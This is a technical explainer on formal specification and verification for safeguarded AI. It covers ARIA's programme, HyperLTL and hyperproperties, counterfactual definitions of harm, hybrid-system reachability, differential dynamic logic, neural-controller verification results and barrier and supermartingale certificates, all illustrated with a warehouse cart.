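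By May 2026, ARIA no longer treated the richer logic as optional. The second version of its programme thesis describes specifications as "probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries", such as a limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. ARIA also wanted the language to cover infinite and continuous state spaces, Bayesian uncertainty, and Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty that can't be assigned probabilities). PCTL's checking algorithm doesn't work directly on these state spaces because it computes a value for each state in turn. The thesis therefore relies on certificates, including supermartingales, which are functions that can prove a bound on a probability without listing the states.

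The programme had also changed. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop machine-learning systems that would use the language, but it cancelled this part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the money to the language and its tools. The programme had concentrated on controllers for physical systems, such as power grids, but now began with cybersecurity. ARIA also gave up hope of a timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

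ARIA lists 22 theory projects, several of which directly concern specifications over trajectories. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads a project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, and Radu Calinescu at the University of York leads one on modelling, verification and synthesis for systems that involve chance. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey are developing a quantitative logic for verified machine learning. Many of the other projects use category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine, to fit different kinds of model together.

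These projects were meant to lead to a single reference work, a dissertation-length definition of the languages. The 2024 call scheduled it for a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026. In May 2026, the thesis still described it as something ARIA aimed to deliver, and in June ARIA's project page still called it the "intended output". As of mid-2026, then, the programme had a list of what the language should express but no published definition of what its formulas mean.

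### How model error weakens a guarantee

Intervals and credal sets help only if they contain the true probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for the possibility that they don't. If the chance of a model error in each step is at most ε, each step multiplies the chance that the model has been right so far by at least 1 − ε, so their calculation gives a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps.

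The same reasoning works for a proof that only limits a probability. Suppose that in every state, the model's probability for any set of next states differs from the true one by at most ε. One can then imagine drawing the real and the modelled next state together, in such a way that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε. The two trajectories agree for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model's probability of a violation is δ, the true probability is therefore at most

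δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For the cart, suppose the modelled chance of a collision is 0.00001 per step and the true chance is 0.00002, so ε = 0.00001. For 100 steps, the formula gives a limit of 0.0009995 + 0.0009995 = 0.001999. The true risk is about 0.001998, which is almost exactly the limit and about twice the modelled risk, although the model's error is only one in 100,000 per step.

Guarantees over long periods need extremely accurate models. To keep 99 per cent confidence over an eight-hour shift of 28,800 steps, the per-step error ε must be below about 0.00000035, or one error in 2.9 million steps. No one can show by testing alone that a model of human behaviour is this accurate.

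The formula is often too pessimistic because it counts every error as a failure. A model that predicts the cart's exact speed is wrong at almost every step, usually by a harmless millimetre per second. If the model predicts a range instead, it is wrong only when the true speed falls outside that range. Wider ranges make ε smaller but δ larger, so engineers have to balance the two.

It is harder to justify any value of ε. A model that omits forklift trucks may be right for weeks and then wrong at every step while a forklift is in the aisle. The policy also affects ε, because an algorithm that searches for high-scoring behaviour can find states where the model's errors raise the score. An estimate of ε from one policy's test drives therefore may not hold for another policy.

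Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can represent its own uncertainty, for example with credal sets. Second, any other approach to safety also rests on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI system can only be seriously dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The third argument is weaker than the other two. A system that succeeds at its plans can predict what matters for them, but people may still be unable to obtain a model that they understand or that covers every side effect in the specification.

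Dalrymple and colleagues also rank models by how much safety they could provide. A neural network trained to simulate the world, whose workings nobody can inspect, ranks near the bottom. Probabilistic models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws rank higher still. A sound abstraction may leave out detail, but it allows every behavior that the detailed model allows, so requirements proved for the abstraction also hold for the detailed model. Since even physical theories are reliable only within certain limits, they suggest making those limits part of the specification. For example, if the cart's braking model assumes a dry floor and a load under 200 kg, the requirements could include G(floor_dry ∧ load_under_200kg). The verifier would then also have to put an upper bound on the probability that the cart leaves these conditions.

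## Specifications that compare trajectories

The warehouse cart sometimes carries controlled drugs, and a thief who watches it from the aisle should not be able to tell when. No trajectory violates this requirement by itself. A cart that stays slow for an extra second after passing someone reveals its cargo only if it behaves differently with other cargo, so an engineer has to compare trajectories with one another. Two other kinds of requirement also need comparisons:

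- Equal treatment: the cart brakes for a wheelchair user exactly as it does for someone on foot at the same distance.
- Bounded reaction: if two series of distance readings never differ by more than 0.1 m, the cart's speeds never differ by more than 0.2 m/s.

No set P of acceptable trajectories can express secrecy. Let a be a trajectory in which the cart carries drugs and stays slow for the extra second, and let b be one in which it carries no drugs and doesn't stay slow. A cart that can only produce a satisfies secrecy, because a watcher has no other trajectory to compare it with, so a must be in P. By the same reasoning, b must be in P. But then a cart whose only possible trajectories are a and b also has all its trajectories in P, even though a watcher can tell from its speed whether it is carrying drugs.

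LTL therefore cannot express secrecy. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) points out that QPTL, which extends LTL to cover every omega-regular property, cannot either. The path quantifiers of CTL and CTL\* do not help. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) explains that in a formula such as AA φ, where A means "on every path", the second A replaces the path chosen by the first, so φ never refers to two paths at once.

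### Hyperproperties and HyperLTL

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty", which *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) defines as a set of permitted sets of behaviours. If ξ is the set of all the system's trajectories and H is the hyperproperty, the system satisfies H if ξ ∈ H. The system satisfies an ordinary specification ψ if ξ ⊆ ψ, so each ψ corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains every subset of ψ.

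Clarkson and colleagues introduced HyperLTL, which adds variables for whole traces to LTL:

ψ ::= ∃π ψ | ∀π ψ | φ

φ ::= p_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The quantifiers ∀π and ∃π range over the system's traces, and p_π means that p is true at the current step of trace π. The temporal operators move along all the traces in step. The thief can see where people are and whether the cart is slow, so one way to write the secrecy requirement is

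∀π ∀π′ (G(close_π ↔ close_π′) → G(slow_π ↔ slow_π′))

This means that if people come close at the same times in two trajectories, the cart is slow at the same times too. It is a variant of what security researchers call observational determinism. Take a system with just these two traces:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close, in both traces | no | yes | no | no |
| slow, in a (drugs) | no | yes | yes | no |
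| slow, in b (no drugs) | no | yes | no | no |

If π and π′ are the same trace, the formula holds trivially. For π = a and π′ = b, the left side holds because *close* has the same values in both traces throughout, but the right side fails at step 2. The system therefore violates the formula, although a system with only one of the traces would satisfy it.

The formula does not include drugs. It requires the position of people to determine when the cart is slow, so it also rules out a cart that brakes later for wheelchair users. It even forbids the cart to slow down for a heavy load, but the engineer can allow this by adding G(heavy_π ↔ heavy_π′) to the left side. Clarkson and colleagues use the same method for a password checker, which has to reveal whether a password is correct but nothing else. For bounded reaction, the engineer would replace the equivalences with numerical comparisons between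 the two traces, as in STL.

### Why alternating quantifiers are expensive

Some systems behave randomly, and then observational determinism is too strong. A weaker form of secrecy requires only that every trajectory has a drug-free lookalike:

∀π ∃π′ (G ¬drugs_π′ ∧ G(close_π ↔ close_π′) ∧ G(slow_π ↔ slow_π′))

The two traces in the table violate this formula as well, because a has no lookalike. Suppose the cart sometimes stays slow for the extra second even when it carries no drugs, and call this trace c. The formula then holds, because c looks like a, and b and c are their own lookalikes. But an engineer who later removes c to save time will break the secrecy of a. Formulas that use only "for all" don't have this problem, since removing trajectories cannot create a pair that violates them.

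They are also easier to check. A program can look for a pair of trajectories that violates the specification by running two copies of the system side by side and applying the LTL algorithm to the combination. A system with a million states has 10¹² pairs of states, but storing one pair takes only twice as many bits as storing one state. For a fixed formula, the memory needed is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the number of states, and the time is polynomial in the number of states.

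With ∀π ∃π′, a violation is a trajectory for which every possible partner fails, so finding one bad pair proves nothing. The program has to take more steps:

1. Build an automaton that reads π and guesses a partner π′ step by step. It accepts the traces that have a partner.
2. Complement this automaton, so that it accepts the traces without one.
3. Search the system for a trajectory that the complement accepts.

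The automaton in step 1 contains a copy of the system, because π′ must be one of the system's own trajectories. The 2^(n log n) growth from complementing therefore applies to the system's states, giving about 10 billion for n = 10 and a number with 3,000 zeros for n = 1,000. Clarkson and colleagues' prototype checked systems of up to 10 states in about 10 seconds or less, but could not handle systems approaching 1,000 states.

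Every further switch between "for all" and "there exists" requires another complement and can add another exponential. Clarkson and colleagues' results give these upper bounds on memory:

| Alternations | In the length of the formula | In the number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | polynomial | logarithmic |
| 1 | exponential | polynomial |
| 2 | doubly exponential | exponential |
| k | tower of k exponentials | tower of k−1 exponentials |

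Model checking for the full logic is decidable but non-elementary. However, every security policy that Clarkson and colleagues formulate needs at most one quantifier alternation.

Bernd Finkbeiner and Christopher Hahn proved in 2016 that satisfiability is undecidable for HyperLTL. It remains decidable if the formula has only "for all" quantifiers. If a set of traces satisfies such a formula, any one of those traces satisfies it alone, so a program can replace every trace variable with the same one and solve an ordinary LTL problem. But "for all" followed by "there exists" can force a model to contain infinitely many traces. For example, a formula can require p to be true exactly once on every trace, and every trace to have a partner on which p comes one step later. Formulas of this kind can encode a computation of unlimited length. Clarkson and colleagues had already proved that satisfiability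 is undecidable for HyperCTL*, a larger logic that also allows trace quantifiers inside temporal operators.

### Comparing probabilities

A lookalike protects the secret only if it is common enough. Suppose the cart stays slow for the extra second on 90 per cent of trips with drugs and 1 per cent of trips without. The ∀∃ formula still holds, but if half of all trips carry drugs, a thief who sees the extra second can be 99 per cent sure that the cart is carrying drugs.

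HyperPCTL, which Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour introduced in 2018, compares probabilities instead. Its variables stand for states of a Markov chain. With *linger* for the extra slow second, the requirement could be that for all starting states s with drugs and s′ without,

|P(F linger_s) − P(F linger_s′)| ≤ 0.01

The cart fails the specification because the difference is 0.89. For a finite Markov chain, a program can compute the probability from each state, much as for PCTL, and then compare every pair of states. A later version for MDPs also quantifies over policies. Checking this version is undecidable in general because it includes the problem of deciding whether some policy satisfies a PCTL formula, which is itself undecidable.

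### Harm compared with doing nothing

Suppose that the probability of an injury in the warehouse during a shift is 0.0030 with the controller running and 0.0025 if the controller does nothing and the cart stays parked, since people also trip and drop boxes. A bound of 0.001 on the probability of harm fails. It fails even if the cart never moves, so the failure alone is not evidence against the controller. A bound on the excess,

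P(harm with the controller) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ 0.001

holds, because the excess is 0.0005. This is the form of specification that ARIA gives as an example of a counterfactual query.

*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) presents PCFTL, a logic for such comparisons. Its main operator, I_@t.P(φ) ⋈ r, bounds the probability of φ if a change I, such as a switch to another policy, had occurred t steps ago. With t = 0, the operator covers what would happen from the present state onward. With t > 0, it covers what would have happened in the circumstances that produced the observed trajectory. The logic can also express the difference between two such probabilities, and thus the bound on the excess.

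The excess is a net figure. In 10,000 shifts, the controller's warehouse has 30 shifts with an injury on average and the parked cart's has 25. Two very different warehouses fit these numbers:

- In warehouse 1, the same 25 shifts have an injury either way, and the cart causes an injury in 5 more.
- In warehouse 2, the cart prevents the injuries in all 25 shifts and causes one in 30 others.

The cart causes harm with probability 0.0005 in warehouse 1 and 0.0030 in warehouse 2. A bound of 0.001 on this probability would therefore hold only in warehouse 1, while the bound on the excess holds in both.

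### What a causal model adds

No amount of trajectory data can distinguish these warehouses, because nobody can run the same shift both with and without the controller. Even if we knew the probability of every trajectory under each policy, we could not tell which trajectory of the parked cart corresponds to a given trajectory of the moving one.

A structural causal model supplies this link by making each new state a fixed function of the previous state, the action and an unobserved random variable, such as whether someone is about to step out from behind a shelf. With the random variables fixed, each policy produces exactly one trajectory, so a trajectory under one policy can be paired with the trajectory under another. Kazemi and Paoletti describe how to compute a counterfactual trajectory by estimating the random variables from an observed trajectory, changing the policy, and running the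 model again with those estimates.

An MDP specifies only transition probabilities, and many causal models are consistent with them. Kazemi and Paoletti chose the Gumbel-Max construction, which assumes that an observed outcome would have stayed the same unless the counterfactual change made some other outcome relatively more likely. This is a reasonable convention, but it cannot be tested using trajectories, so a counterfactual guarantee rests on an assumption that an ordinary PCTL guarantee doesn't need.

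### Two definitions of harm

Turning "the system never harms anyone" into a specification requires formal definitions of harm and causation, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. Philosophers have not agreed on how to define harm, but in 2022 two groups proposed formal definitions, both based on causal models.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action ā. Let U be the affected person's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for them. For action a and outcome y, the harm is the expected value of

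max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

where y* is the outcome that ā would have produced. Benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. In their main example, half of all patients survive a disease without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 causes no harm, because nobody dies who would otherwise have lived. Treatment 2 causes a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the probability that a patient is allergic but would have recovered untreated.

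This multiplication assumes that the allergy is independent of the ability to recover. If only patients who would have died anyway were allergic, treatment 2 would cause no harm. If only patients who would have recovered were allergic, its harm would be 0.2. The survival rates are the same in all three cases.

Richens and colleagues prove that the expected utility of a minus that of ā always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For treatment 2, this is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.4 − 0.1. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. They propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how much worse it is to cause harm than to fail to help. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, based on trial data, they found doses that reduced harm by 90 per cent while reducing the treatment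 effect by only 2 per cent. The 90 per cent figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have responded without the drug.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d instead of a default action. An action harms someone if

- H1: their utility is below d, and
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

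H2 uses a definition of causation that allows some facts to be held fixed at their actual values. In one example, Bob's car comes upon a stationary vehicle too close for him to take over in time. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob suffers a minor injury, with utility 0.5. A collision would have injured him severely, with utility 0, and d is 1, the utility of no injury. H1 holds. H2 also holds, because if the car had driven on, with the fact that it did not hit the stationary vehicle held fixed, Bob would have been unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore caused his injury and harmed him.

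Beckers and colleagues call a harm strict only if the alternative would not have led to something worse. Driving on would have led to something worse, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If the model includes the option of alerting Bob, and he would in fact have swerved to safety, he suffered strict harm.

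Holding facts fixed solves a standard problem. If one thief robs Bob a moment before a second thief would have, Bob is no worse off than if the first thief had done nothing, yet the first thief surely harmed him. Richens and colleagues count this as harm by excluding the first theft's effect on the second thief. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to exclude gives the modeller too much freedom.

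Richens and colleagues reply that holding facts fixed counts too many things as harm. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if one holds fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

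Richens and colleagues' definition is more practical for a specification that a program must check, since the verifier only has to compute an expected value in a causal model. Deciding whether harm occurred under Beckers and colleagues' definition is intractable in general because it may involve trying every combination of facts to hold fixed. They expect the relevant models to be small, but a model of the cart with five variables at each of 100 steps has 500 variables.

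### Choosing the baseline

Both definitions and the bound on the excess depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a human driver with an injury probability of 0.0015, the excess is then 0.0015 and the bound of 0.001 fails, although the controller hasn't changed. If the baseline is an old cart with an injury probability of 0.0100, even a controller three times as dangerous would pass.

Beckers and colleagues consider this dependence on a default utility a feature. A waiter who receives no tip can claim harm in the United States, where tips are expected, but not in much of Europe. The two cases have the same causal structure but different default utilities. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient through euthanasia may likewise disagree about the default. The definition identifies the source of such disputes but does not settle them.

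Richens and colleagues answer that harm is comparative, like the effect of a drug, which can be measured only against a specified control treatment. Beckers and colleagues had objected that a doctor who follows clinical guidelines can still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction, but that the comparison shows no harm if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues respond that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply moral approval. To find out whether the drug itself was harmful, one should compare it with no treatment.

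These replies show that a baseline is unavoidable, but not that every choice is acceptable. A developer who could choose the baseline after seeing the results could make almost any controller pass, so someone other than the developer should fix it in advance. Drug researchers likewise name the control before the trial. Whoever fixes the baseline could also list several and require the bound to hold for each, which amounts to comparing the controller with the safest of them.

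A specification that compares a system's behavior with doing nothing must set a time for the comparison to start. Suppose a cart leaves its dock and parks across a fire exit. If the comparison starts after the cart parks, doing nothing also leaves the exit blocked, so the cart can stay there without adding any excess harm. If it starts before the cart leaves its dock, the blocked exit counts as excess harm. In PCFTL, the number t sets the starting time.

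### Counterfactuals in temporal logic

The philosopher David Lewis proposed another way to interpret counterfactuals, in which "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true" holds if, among the situations where φ is true, ψ is true in those most similar to the actual situation. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023) extended this account to infinite trajectories in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*. Under one natural measure of similarity, trajectory 1 is at least as close to the actual trajectory as trajectory 2 is if every change in trajectory 1 also occurs in trajectory 2.

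With this measure, there may be several closest trajectories. Suppose that braking would have prevented an accident but sounding the horn would not. Among the trajectories in which the cart brakes or sounds its horn, the closest are one with only braking and one with only the horn, and neither is closer than the other. The statement "if the cart had braked or sounded its horn, there would have been no accident" is true under Lewis's original rule, because the braking trajectory alone satisfies the rule. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore added an operator that also takes the horn trajectory into account.

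There may also be no closest trajectory. For example, if the cart actually docks infinitely often, the condition "if it had docked only finitely often" has no closest trajectory, because for every trajectory in which the cart stops docking, there is a closer one in which it stops later. The semantics handles this by requiring ψ to hold in all trajectories that meet the condition and are sufficiently close to the actual one.

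*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) combines these counterfactuals with LTL and a knowledge operator. An agent knows something if it is true on every trajectory that matches what the agent has observed so far. The paper uses the logic to specify that a rejected job applicant always knows some set of attributes that would have led to an offer. In its example, the recruiter and the applicant make their choices at the same time. The requirement holds if the applicant later learns what the recruiter wanted, but fails if that stays hidden, because whatever attributes the applicant might have presented, the recruiter may have wanted others.

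Finkbeiner and Siber proved that model checking is decidable for this logic on finite systems by translating it into a first-order logic that quantifies over traces. To their knowledge, this was the first such result for temporal and counterfactual operators nested in any order. Checking can still take a lot of computation, because the definition of a single counterfactual can alternate between "for all" and "there exists" over trajectories.

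The verdict also depends on the measure of similarity, just as a verdict of harm depends on the baseline. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes work on finding the smallest change to an MDP policy, and other work that allows a trajectory to differ from the actual one in at most k actions. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) adds a formula for background knowledge so that the generated alternatives follow known rules about the order of events. In the hiring example, Finkbeiner and Siber suggest that the applicant's measure might exclude trajectories in which her gender is different, because she cannot act on an explanation based on her gender. An auditor checking whether the recruiter treats men and women equally would need to include those trajectories.

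## Proving specifications for continuous systems and neural controllers

The algorithms that check LTL, PCTL and HyperLTL formulas work on finite models, but a real cart moves continuously while its controller switches between modes such as cruising and braking. This combination of continuous motion and discrete switching makes the cart a hybrid system. Proving even R1, that the cart never comes within 2 m of a person, means solving a reachability problem, which requires showing that no trajectory enters a forbidden region of an infinite state space.

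### Why reachability is undecidable

A hybrid automaton is a finite automaton with real-valued variables. Each state, or mode, has a law for how the variables change, and a transition between modes can test or reset the variables. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls at 2 to 4 cm/s or rises at 1 to 3 cm/s, depending on the position of a valve.

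No algorithm can decide reachability for all hybrid automata, even if every variable changes at a constant rate in each mode. Henzinger and colleagues prove this by encoding a two-counter machine, the same kind of simple computer that Chodil and Kučera used for PCTL. In a water-tank version of the encoding, a level of 2⁻ⁿ metres represents the number n. To add 1, the tank drains at 2 cm/s while an empty tank fills at 1 cm/s, until the first tank is empty. The second tank then holds half as much, 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ metres. Draining at 1 cm/s and filling at 2 cm/s doubles the level and so subtracts 1. The number is 0 exactly when the level is 1 m, which a transition can test. If the forbidden region is the mode in which the machine halts, an algorithm for reachability would solve the halting problem.

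Reachability is undecidable even for some much simpler systems. It is decidable for timed automata, whose clocks all run at the same rate, but Henzinger and colleagues showed that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, makes it undecidable.

The encoding needs unlimited precision. After 40 additions, the water level is less than a trillionth of a metre, smaller than an atom. The result therefore doesn't rule out verifying a real cart. Engineers can restrict the dynamics, accept answers correct up to a small error, or prove a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

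### Restricted dynamics and approximate answers

Henzinger and colleagues identified a large decidable class of automata, in which each variable's rate stays within a fixed interval in each mode, as in the water tank. The automaton must never compare two variables that follow different laws, and it must give a variable a new value whenever that variable's law changes. Reachability is then solvable in PSPACE. The algorithm turns an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks by tracking the lowest and highest possible value of each variable.

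The rule that a variable must be given a new value whenever its law changes excludes most vehicles. When the cart switches from cruising to braking, the law for its position changes, so the model would have to discard the cart's current position and assign a new one.

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke took the second approach in 2012. The engineer writes "some trajectory enters the forbidden region" as a formula about real numbers, with limits on the duration and the number of mode switches, and chooses a tolerance δ. The algorithm determines either that the formula is false, so the system is safe within those limits, or that relaxing the formula's conditions by δ makes it true.

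Suppose δ is 0.01 m and the cart's closest possible approach is 2.005 m. Both answers are correct, because the cart never comes within 2 m but does come within 2.01 m. An engineer who gets the second answer can try a smaller δ or decide that the design is too close to a violation. The method handles sines, exponentials and the solutions of many differential equations, for which the exact problem is undecidable in general. It doesn't cover trips of unlimited length.

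### Differential dynamic logic

The third approach can cover unlimited time. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL), published in 2008, is a language for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. It describes a system as a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations. The following program describes a cart approaching a stationary person, where d is the distance between them, v the cart's speed, A its maximum acceleration and b its braking rate. The controller makes a new decision at least once every T seconds.

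((?C; a := A) ∪ a := −b; t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T})*

The meaning of a program is the set of pairs (start state, end state) that its runs connect:

- a := A changes the value of a to A and nothing else.
- ?C continues if condition C holds. Otherwise the run has no end state.
- {x′ = f(x) & Q} follows the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true.
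- α ∪ β runs either α or β, and α; β runs α and then β.
- α* repeats α any number of times, including zero.

The formula [α]P holds in a state if P is true after every run of α from that state, and ⟨α⟩P holds if P is true after at least one run. Since the differential equation can stop at any moment, [α](d ≥ 2) means that d ≥ 2 holds at every instant of the trip, and therefore expresses R1.

The proof uses the invariant from the discussion of safety properties, that the distance is at least 2 m plus the braking distance:

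J: d ≥ 2 + v²/(2b)

While the cart brakes, d falls at rate v and v²/(2b) also falls at rate v, so the gap between the two sides of J stays the same. This shows that braking preserves J without solving the differential equations. If the cart instead accelerates for T seconds, it moves vT + AT²/2 closer and its braking distance grows. Working out both effects gives the condition under which J still holds afterwards:

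C: d ≥ 2 + v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(vT + AT²/2)

For b = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, a cart moving at 1 m/s may accelerate only if it is at least 3.34 m from the person. The proof holds for all positive values of A, b and T and any number of decisions. It doesn't cover a person walking towards the cart or a delay in the brakes' response unless the engineer adds them to the program.

Platzer proved that his calculus can derive every valid dL formula, given all true facts about differential equations as axioms. Validity is still undecidable, because no algorithm can supply all those facts. A person or a search procedure often has to find an invariant such as J. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then checks each proof step with a small trusted core.

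When C holds, the program does not specify how the controller chooses, so the proof covers every controller that accelerates only when C holds. The controller can be a neural network if the engineer proves that the network respects C for all inputs, or if a separate program checks C during operation. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the prover to cars with neural controllers.

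### Computing reachable sets

A reachability tool needs no invariant from the engineer. It computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within a given time. For a neural controller that updates its output at fixed intervals, the main steps are:

1. Start with a set that contains all permitted initial states, usually a box with a range for each variable.
2. Compute a set that contains every output the network can produce for states in the current set.
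3. Compute a set that contains every state the physical system can pass through until the next update, for any of those outputs.
4. If this set overlaps the forbidden region, report "unknown". Otherwise, continue from step 2 with the states at the end of the interval.

The tool usually cannot compute these sets exactly, so it computes larger ones, called over-approximations. Suppose a network with two neurons determines how hard the cart brakes from e, its distance to the left or right of the lane's centre:

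braking = ReLU(e) + ReLU(−e)

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the braking is |e|. If e lies between −1 and 1, the braking lies between 0 and 1. A tool that tracks only ranges computes that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, then bounds the sum between 0 and 2, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons are never active together. If braking above 1.5 would tip the load, the tool cannot rule out tipping. Splitting the range of e at 0 fixes this, since one neuron is inactive throughout each half and the tool then computes the correct range.

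A "safe" result is reliable because the computed set contains every real trajectory. The set can also contain states that no real trajectory reaches, and an overlap with the forbidden region may consist only of these, so the tool has to find an actual violation before it can report that the system is unsafe. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA checks that run again with reachable sets, because rounding errors could make an ordinary simulation wrong.

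The excess can also grow from step to step. If each step makes the set 1 per cent too wide and these errors compound, the set is about 145 times its correct width after 500 steps.

Tools can also work backwards from a goal. Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues define the backward reachable set as the states from which some choice of inputs can bring the system to a target without violating given constraints. For ¬breach U docked, the target is the dock and the constraint is the absence of a breach. The tool must under-approximate this set, even though that may leave out some good states, because an over-approximation could include states from which the cart can't dock safely. Negation swaps the two kinds of approximation, since the complement of a set that is too large is too small. Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues' toolbox therefore checks that the approximations in a nested formula are compatible.

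### Results for neural controllers in 2026

The ARCH-COMP competition, whose falsification results appear above, has a separate category for proofs about neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools that attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table shows how long three of the tools took to verify some of the requirements.

| System | State variables | Layers × neurons | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
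|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

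Network size does not explain the differences. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons, and all three tools verified the unicycle within 11 seconds. The quadrotor's network has only 192 neurons, but the quadrotor starts from a box with six uncertain variables. CROWN-Reach had to split this box into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only for a box with sides 100 times shorter, which has a trillionth of the volume.

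Training also affects verification time. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but the developers trained one on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified that one about 180 times faster than the other.

The docking benchmark has remained unsolved for another year. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its nonlinear requirement that the spacecraft's speed stay below a limit that depends on its distance. The starting conditions also leave little room for over-approximation. At the closest starting position, about 99 m away, the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s, just below the limit of 0.403 m/s.

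In the cart-pole benchmark, a controller updates every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds to balance a pole. CORA verified the controller only after each side of the starting box was reduced to 40 per cent of its original length. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the many control steps make the over-approximation worse.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found that a pendulum controller violates its requirement, while the other three tools verified the same controller. These results do not conflict, because the controller updates every 0.05 seconds in the original benchmark and the tools therefore analysed different systems.

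Sasaki and colleagues kept the 2025 benchmarks, and the set of solved problems barely changed. The main improvement was speed. For example, JuliaReach needed 14 minutes instead of 40 for a double pendulum. All the networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise names scalability as an open challenge in verifying neural networks, along with the limited range of expressible properties.

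### Barrier functions

Reachable sets follow a system step by step, which gets harder as the time covered grows. A barrier function avoids this by proving safety for all time with conditions on single states. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for hybrid systems in 2004. For a system with dynamics x′ = f(x), it is enough to find a function B such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x,
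- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x, and
- B never increases along a trajectory, that is, ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 for every state x.

B starts at or below 0 and never increases along a trajectory, so the trajectory cannot reach an unsafe state, where B is positive. For a cart that brakes in front of a standing person, B = 2 + v²/(2b) − d works because it is positive whenever d is below 2 m and stays constant during braking. This B is another form of the invariant J.

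One way to find a barrier function is to choose a polynomial with unknown coefficients and have a program solve for them. Deciding whether a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but a program can efficiently search for a way to write it as a sum of squares, as in 2x² − 2x + 1 = x² + (x − 1)². If the search fails, the system may still be safe, because a different polynomial or another kind of function might work.

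A barrier function is an example of a certificate, a mathematical object that proves a system meets its specification and is easier to check than to find. ARIA wants AI systems to search for certificates and a small trusted program to check them. A bug or deception in the search then can't cause a false proof to be accepted, although the model of the system or the specification could still be wrong.

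### Supermartingales

For systems that involve chance, the barrier must not increase on average. Such a function is a supermartingale. Suppose V is never negative, V(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state x, and from every other state

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x)

where E is the expected value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x₀ is then at most V(x₀). To see why, stop the process as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. The expected value of V after n steps is at most V(x₀). It is also at least the probability that the process has become unsafe by then, because V is at least 1 in those cases and never negative in the others. Since this holds for every n, it also holds without a time limit.

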